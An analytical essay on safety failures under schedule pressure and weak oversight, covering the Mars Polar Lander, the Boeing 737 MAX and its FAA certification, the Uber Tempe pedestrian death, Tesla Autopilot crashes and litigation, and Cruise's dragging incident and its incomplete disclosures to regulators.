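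3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any were still on. The pulse had ended, so the sensor passed.
4. The software now had a working sensor and a recorded touchdown, which it had never erased. It shut down the engines.

One more line of code would have erased the false record, and engineers added it to a similar lander planned for 2001. The earlier lander's system requirements required the software to ignore the sensors until the spacecraft was near the ground. But the engineers who wrote the more detailed software requirements left that rule out, and nobody tested for it.

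A test in June 1997 had shown the false pulse. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the code without the specialist responsible for the sensors, and did not consider the pulse. They had a better chance to catch the problem in June 1998, when they unfolded the legs with the flight software running. But technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the test did not reveal it. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again.

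The board does not say why the test was not repeated. The launch was still seven months away, so the date alone does not explain the omission. A staff shortage might, and the technicians may also have thought that pushing on the footpads was enough. The evidence that a repeat test would have caught the fault is much stronger. Spaceflight Now reported that when engineers later tested the 2001 lander, the sensors tripped in four of five trials.

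After losing the orbiter, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could destroy the lander. They identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. A description of the design could not reveal that the software behaved differently from what Lockheed Martin had intended. The experts' final report was dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

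The budget also affected the investigation. The project had decided to spend money only on work that directly helped the lander land safely, so it omitted the equipment to send data during the descent, and senior managers agreed. The board found compelling evidence for the false touchdown signal but, without flight data, could not rule out six other plausible failures.

Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander and disappeared on the same day. Their project had planned a landing-impact test of a complete, powered probe. It cancelled the test for documented reasons, partly because of the schedule and partly because it had another use for the test probe. Senior managers at JPL and NASA approved the cancellation. The board could not identify a probable cause of the loss, so nobody knows whether the test would have prevented it.

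### Commercial pressure on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, Airbus's new version of the A320. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, and the first airline began flying it that May. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that production pressures, together with flawed design criteria and wrong assumptions about pilots, kept Boeing from taking a safer course.

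WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports the committee's finding that Boeing's staff were under intense pressure to control costs and keep to the schedule. Senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said the clocks made it clear to employees that the timetable mattered more than safety. The clocks show that managers cared about the date, but the claim that they put it ahead of safety is Larsen's interpretation. He had little political reason to exaggerate, though, because his district had Boeing factories and thousands of Boeing employees.

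The aim of avoiding simulator training affected the aircraft more directly. The committee identifies Level B training, which does not require a simulator, as a design objective for the MAX, and describes a plan to downplay MCAS. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, and rejected adding a light to indicate MCAS to the crew. This suggests that pursuing a sales target left pilots unaware of a system that could push the nose down.

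It is less certain how much the pilots' ignorance of MCAS contributed to the crashes. The Lion Air crew who survived the same fault the night before flight 610 had no description of MCAS either, and Boeing had sent information to the airlines by the time of the Ethiopian crash.

The evidence linking the schedule to the missing test of the stronger MCAS is weaker. The reasons engineers recorded in June 2016 for deciding against further flight tests were technical. People who are short of time may accept a technical argument too easily, but that is an inference about the engineers' state of mind.

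The committee also examined pressure to keep production moving at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. No investigation has established that this pressure contributed to either crash. The faulty sensor on flight 610 was a replacement installed after the plane left the factory.

Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said the Democrats had begun by concluding that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". This is a fair concern about any inquiry into pressure, since investigators who expect to find pressure can mistake ordinary management for it. But it casts little doubt on the internal records of what Boeing built and left out. Boeing's response acknowledged "the mistakes we have made" and said the company had changed as a result.

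### When pressure counts as a cause

Every engineering project has a deadline and a budget, so anyone who looks for schedule or cost pressure after an accident will find some, yet most projects do not end in disaster. Traditional management does not guarantee success either. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993 on a project run by the older methods. Mars Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor both succeeded using at least some of the new ones. JPL's review board warned against rejecting all the cost-saving methods used on the lander, many of which it considered sound.

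The independent team's comparison partly answers this objection because it included successes. Of the six missions it studied, Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder had adequate margins and succeeded, while Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 had inadequate margins and failed. But the team judged the margins after it knew the outcomes, and the two successful Mars missions also had more experienced managers.

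The sixth mission, Deep Space 1, was a technology test that also began without adequate margins. Its managers reduced its scope and delayed the launch by several months, and it succeeded. They made these changes before anyone knew the outcome, so the changes were not made in hindsight. One mission proves little, but this one suggests that pressure is most dangerous when nobody can relax the target.

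The table separates the evidence that a target caused an omission from the evidence that the omission mattered.

| Case | Work left out | Did a target cause the omission? | Would the work have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Full involvement of JPL's specialists | Yes, documented: managers wanted to save money | Probably |
| Mars Polar Lander | A repeat of the leg test | Inferred: there is no recorded reason | Very probably |
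| Deep Space 2 | Impact test of a complete, powered probe | Partly, documented: schedule was one of two reasons | Unknown |
| 737 MAX | Information about MCAS for pilots | Probably: the training target gave Boeing a motive | Possibly, mainly on flight 610 |
| 737 MAX | Simulator test of the stronger MCAS with a false reading | Inferred: recorded reasons were technical | Probably, if the test included realistic alarms and typical pilots |

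Mars Climate Orbiter is perhaps the only case with strong evidence in both columns. Even there, the money saved explains the absence of specialists better than it explains why the navigators did not file a formal report, which would have cost very little.

A target can also do harm even when no test is cut, by shifting the burden of proof. If work continues until someone shows that it is unsafe, anyone with a doubt must gather evidence, which takes time and staff that the target may already have removed. The space writer James Oberg compares the Mars losses to the *Challenger* disaster, before which managers challenged worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was not safe. A commentary in The Space Review claims that managers refused to respond to the orbiter's navigators until the navigators could prove the spacecraft was off course. NASA's board describes failures on both sides, in which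 the navigators did not explain their concerns effectively and the spacecraft team did not understand them. In both accounts, the orbiter continued on a path that nobody had shown to be safe.

A Boeing test pilot's slow response in 2012 was a reason to doubt the hazard rating for MCAS, but it didn't prove the rating wrong, and Boeing kept it. Keeping the rating would have been harder if the engineers had been required to show that ordinary crews could cope with the stronger version of MCAS.

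The authority to stop work matters for the same reason. Reviewers of the lander sometimes raised the right concerns, but the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answers without an independent technical check. JPL's board recommended sending each answer back to the person who had raised the concern. That person could not veto the project's decision but could take an unresolved problem to senior managers. WHYY reported that some Boeing employees' safety concerns never reached the FAA, which had delegated part of its approval work to Boeing's own staff.

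A right to stop is of little use if managers won't accept the delay or expense. Missing a launch window to Mars means waiting about 26 months, but the independent team argued that this was still better than flying a spacecraft that wasn't ready. NASA's Mishap Investigation Board similarly argued that an underfunded project should obtain more money or consider cancellation before continuing. Both recommendations require someone to decide before launch, when the delay or extra cost is certain and an accident is only a possibility.

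## Counting on a human operator as the last safeguard

Boeing rated the danger of MCAS on the assumption that pilots would correct a false activation within seconds. Uber also depended on people when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona. The software was unfinished and the company expected it to make mistakes, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe while the employee was looking down towards her phone.

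### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second account of the crash based on the system's records.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

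Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It also assigned the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
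|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
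| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but three-tenths of a second later that maneuver was no longer possible.

The car still did not brake. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second the system rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not warn her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the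 woman at 39 mph, having slowed by a few miles per hour because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the system could increase its braking only gradually. By the same calculation, the faster increase that Uber later allowed would have reduced it to about 23 mph. Better prediction would have made a bigger difference. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. Uber ran this test itself, after changing the software in response to the crash, but the result is plausible because the original sensors had detected her even earlier.

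The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radar might interfere, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, its simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the pedestrian braking worked. But when the British firm Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

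### The operator and the company

Video from inside the car showed that, while it was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's records contradict this.

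The NTSB found that people could see much better at the crash site than the car's video suggests. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly along the road saw a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

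The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

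This ranking is questionable. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would software that kept track of the woman's previous positions. The pilots' federation IFALPA worries about people reading only the probable cause, which in this case covers the phone but not the software.

Uber's self-driving cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorized dummies to train operators for this hazard, but its software designers had not accounted for it. The self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

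Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After a tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had no second person to notice what they missed, and recording events gave them a reason to look away from the road.

Uber prohibited phone use and could have enforced the rule with its cameras, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The checks were not random, so this number doesn't measure how common phone use was, but it was a clear reason to check more often. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed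 the route 73 times and received a reward for good performance.

Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. The state required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Companies that kept someone in the car only had to follow ordinary traffic rules, so Uber submitted no statement. Officials did not ask how Uber chose, trained or supervised its operators. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 Arizona had not changed the rules for other developers. California required a permit, and Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit system after the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules improve safety.

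Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked immediately even if that could only soften a collision. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It did this within nine months, which suggests that the radar conflict was never a strong reason to turn the braking off. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for a halt to testing.

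### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work, yet has to take over when conditions are unusual and time is short. Bainbridge also cited research on vigilance, which found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens.

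A 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, one of those the NTSB cites, tested how well people catch faults that an automatic system misses. Volunteers flew a simple computer simulation in 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 percent of those faults. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 percent. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well in both conditions.

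The experiment suggests that people stop checking a machine when it behaves consistently and they have something else to do. Volunteers in a laboratory have less reason to concentrate than someone in a moving car, so the percentages do not apply to driving. But even the more reliable setting missed one fault in eight, far more than people would accept from a driving system on public roads. Other research cited by the board found that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Improving the software can therefore make the person supervising it less effective.

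Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that researchers use the word "complacency" too freely. Someone monitoring several things cannot watch them all at once, and will sometimes miss a rare failure even when dividing attention sensibly. To show complacency, a researcher would need to know how often the person should have looked. Designers should therefore expect even a conscientious supervisor to miss some failures, though this hardly excuses an operator for watching television.

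The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The records only partly support this. Her phone began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. She may have become complacent over the 73 earlier trips, or been willing to break the rule from the start. Checking the recordings would have been a sensible precaution in either case.

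The case for adding a second operator is weaker than the case for checking whether the operator is paying attention. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the television show, but two people can also become complacent together. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator in 2001 and found that two-person crews were no better than single pilots at avoiding errors caused by trusting automation. A camera that tracks where an operator is looking avoids this problem, although it cannot detect whether the operator is thinking about the road. The same limits apply to people who supervise software from a desk, such as the OpenAI staff who judged an alert in July 2026.

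### Autopilot and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot gives ordinary customers a similar supervisory job. It steers and keeps a safe distance from other traffic, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. Uber could select its operators, train them for three weeks and dismiss them, but Tesla has to rely mostly on the design of the car, its instructions and its warnings.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In its 2017 report, the NTSB criticized the way Tesla monitored drivers, because force on the steering wheel shows that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. The NTSB also found that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, including this highway, where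 traffic could cross.

The NTSB asked six manufacturers to restrict such systems to suitable conditions and to find better ways of detecting inattention. The board noted in its Tempe report that most replied with plans. Its chairman said Tesla was the exception at a February 2020 meeting on another fatal Autopilot crash, which happened in Mountain View, California, five days after the Tempe crash. The Mountain View driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

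The NTSB did not always rank the operator's inattention above the system's design. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, and the board's probable cause included both the driver's inattention and a design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". Two months after that finding, the board listed Uber's decisions only as contributing factors in the Tempe crash. Uber's rules required more of its operator than Tesla's did of its customers, which may explain the difference, but Uber's system also did nothing when the operator looked away for 26 seconds.

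The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, can require a recall. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars because their controls might not prevent misuse of Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

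NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, close to the time available in Tempe. On the same day, the agency opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse.

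### Who is responsible when the driver looks away

Tesla argues that the driver is responsible, because the company tells drivers to stay attentive and they agree. A Florida jury considered this argument in 2025, in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

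Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The company had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

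The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility, not physical causation. The verdict shows that jurors can hold a driver mainly to blame and still blame a company for relying on that driver. Tesla still argues that driver error, not a design defect, caused the crash (CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). In July 2026, business groups asked the federal appeals court to reject the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) contends that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The first objection has some legal force, but it does not answer the safety criticism. In 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB had recommended better monitoring and limits on use.

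Tesla's position is strongest when the driver overrides the system. In a more recent case in Texas, a Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Better tracking of the driver's gaze might not prevent such a crash.

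Tesla also argues that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and about one per 702,000 miles for all American drivers. If these figures measured Autopilot's effect, they would outweigh the evidence from individual crashes.

The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that cars crash 0.4 times per million miles on highways and 2 times on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles are on highways, the overall rates are 0.48 with Autopilot and 1.52 without it. Autopilot would appear to be about three times as safe even though it had no effect. Drivers also tend to switch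 it off in difficult conditions, so the hardest miles count as manual driving.

The comparison with all American drivers has further problems. Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners may drive differently. NHTSA's 2024 review also found that Tesla learns of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes. A fair comparison would match roads, conditions, cars and drivers, and count crashes the same way on both sides. These problems do not show that Autopilot is dangerous, and it may well prevent some crashes, but Tesla's published rates are not enough to determine whether it is dangerous.

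Outsiders have little data to help them do better. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings on three more deaths. The filings list either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, as engaged, but the public versions are redacted. A system can be engaged during a crash without causing it, and readers would need the redacted details to tell whether it did.

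On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over by conventional means. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will consider how far that certification depended on Tesla's own judgement that some standards do not apply.

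## Oversight that relies on the company's own account

Tesla could put the Cybercab into service without prior approval because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can only check afterwards. Aviation law is stricter, since the FAA must approve the design of a new type of airliner before any airline can carry passengers in it. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks, an arrangement called delegated certification. In both systems, the regulator learns what a company has built, and how it might fail, mainly from the company.

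### How the FAA delegates its work

Certifying an airliner takes thousands of decisions about whether a part or function meets a rule. The FAA does not have the staff to make them all, and the engineers who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. In March 2019, the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that taking back the work it delegates to manufacturers would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

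The company employees who make these decisions for the FAA are called authorized representatives. The FAA used to appoint engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. Since 2009 it has authorized Boeing as an organization, and Boeing chooses the representatives. They report to managers in a Boeing unit that answers to the FAA. At the time of the crashes, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the work of about 1,500 representatives.

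Representatives act for the regulator while the manufacturer decides their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The survey shows that the problem extended beyond a few unhappy people, but not how often pressure changed a decision.

The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, mainly about features that look new or dangerous. But it usually knows only what the company has told it about a feature. A company that describes a new function as a small change to an old one can reduce the scrutiny it receives, even if unintentionally.

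### What the reviews found about MCAS

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. The House committee found that an authorized representative had agreed to this. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have had to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each MAX if the aircraft required extra training, according to Courthouse News.

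On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Its training specialists did not know that MCAS would now also work at low speed, although some of its flight-test staff did. The pilot's messages from that November suggest that he had only just learned of the change himself.

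Two reviews explain how the FAA could miss this. The first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came from a panel that the FAA had set up, with members from NASA and from regulators in Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere. It found that MCAS was never evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents (quoted by Reuters). The FAA had assigned too few specialists, and they knew too little about MCAS to judge how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives (AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)).

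The second review, the Transportation Department Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology added to an existing aircraft model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

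The House committee went further and accused FAA managers of overruling their own specialists at Boeing's request. Its main examples were disputes over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine and over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither issue contributed to the two MAX crashes. The disputes are evidence that managers deferred to Boeing, but both sides of a technical dispute can be reasonable, and managers sometimes have to overrule specialists as part of their job.

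### Between the two crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December, the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. The agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the failure correctly.

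FAA managers judged the risk acceptable for the few months the correction would take. The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes in 45 years works out to one every three years, and it assumed a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, while only a few hundred were then in service. On those numbers, a second crash within five months was very unlikely. The crash that followed was strong evidence that the estimate was too low, probably because it relied on the same optimism about pilots as Boeing's hazard rating. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with public safety". The FAA had calculated the odds, but with an assumption that the first crash had already put in doubt.

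### The case for delegation

The Inspector General noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record. American passenger airlines had no fatal crash between February 2009 and the MAX accidents, and the FAA used delegation throughout that period. This is some evidence that delegation worked for the designs it usually covered. But better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and the record provides little evidence about how well delegation works for a function like MCAS, which was new to the 737.

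The committee argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". The crashes show that the rules had a gap, but delegation may not have been the reason. If FAA engineers had reviewed the same documents themselves, they would not have found a complete description of MCAS either. They would have had to ask for one or test the aircraft, and more staff would have helped only if they had the time and expertise to do that.

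The committee called it "inconceivable and inexcusable" that Boeing had withheld the 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but conceded that no rule required the company to share it (Courthouse News). The committee saw this as a reason to require disclosure.

### The 2020 law and the end of the criminal case

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, particularly about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee chosen to act on its behalf, and must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical features. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with these employees.

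How much this changed is less clear. Two months later, the Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify serious new risks at Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions such as pay. Criticism of the relationship also came from outside the House Democrats. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification.

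The criminal case was narrower than any of these reviews. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022. The charge concerned what Boeing employees told the FAA about MCAS, so no court had to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a single sensor.

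In May 2024, the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor (The Texas Lawbook). In May 2025, the department signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing (*In re Ryan*). Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and spending on safety, and could choose its own compliance consultant in place of a monitor (Fortune, 2025).

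O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety, but concluded that the law gave him no basis to refuse (FlightGlobal). On 31 March 2026, the appeals court rejected the families' challenges, ruling that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the challenge premature in 2023. In April, the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

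The case therefore ended with a company that had broken one promise to police itself making another, with no independent monitor to check it.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for an instant, then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

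Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators. Cruise published both reports, with much of the engineering analysis redacted (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent concluded that the first impact was probably unavoidable. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the car would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her. It began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A typical human driver would not have avoided her either.

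What the car did next depended on where its software located the collision. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over after a side collision to avoid blocking traffic. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so it looked for somewhere else to stop.

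The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person's. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

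### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged 77 colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath it. Senior managers discussed this at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. Cruise then briefed several agencies, and its staff planned to play them a 45-second video that showed the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and answer questions.

| Agency | The video on 3 October | Did they discuss the dragging? | When the agency received the full video |
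|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Kept freezing; the presenter may also have paused it and not resumed | No | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Played clearly, several times | Yes, after officials asked | Watched it in the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Not shown; Cruise says it offered, the commission's analyst says it did not | No | 19 October |

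Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement, but did not mention it when NHTSA did not ask. According to colleagues, one participant said after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet".

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to lawyers who had worked on that morning's briefing. He filed the second a week later without review. The third report, in November, mentioned the dragging after GM pressed for it.

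Cruise gave reporters worse information. Early that morning, before they knew about the dragging, its press staff had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They kept giving it to journalists into the afternoon, even though senior members of the team knew by then that it was false. Cruise's managers decided not to correct the statement because they were intent on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed the company for the original collision.

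### An inquiry paid for by its subject

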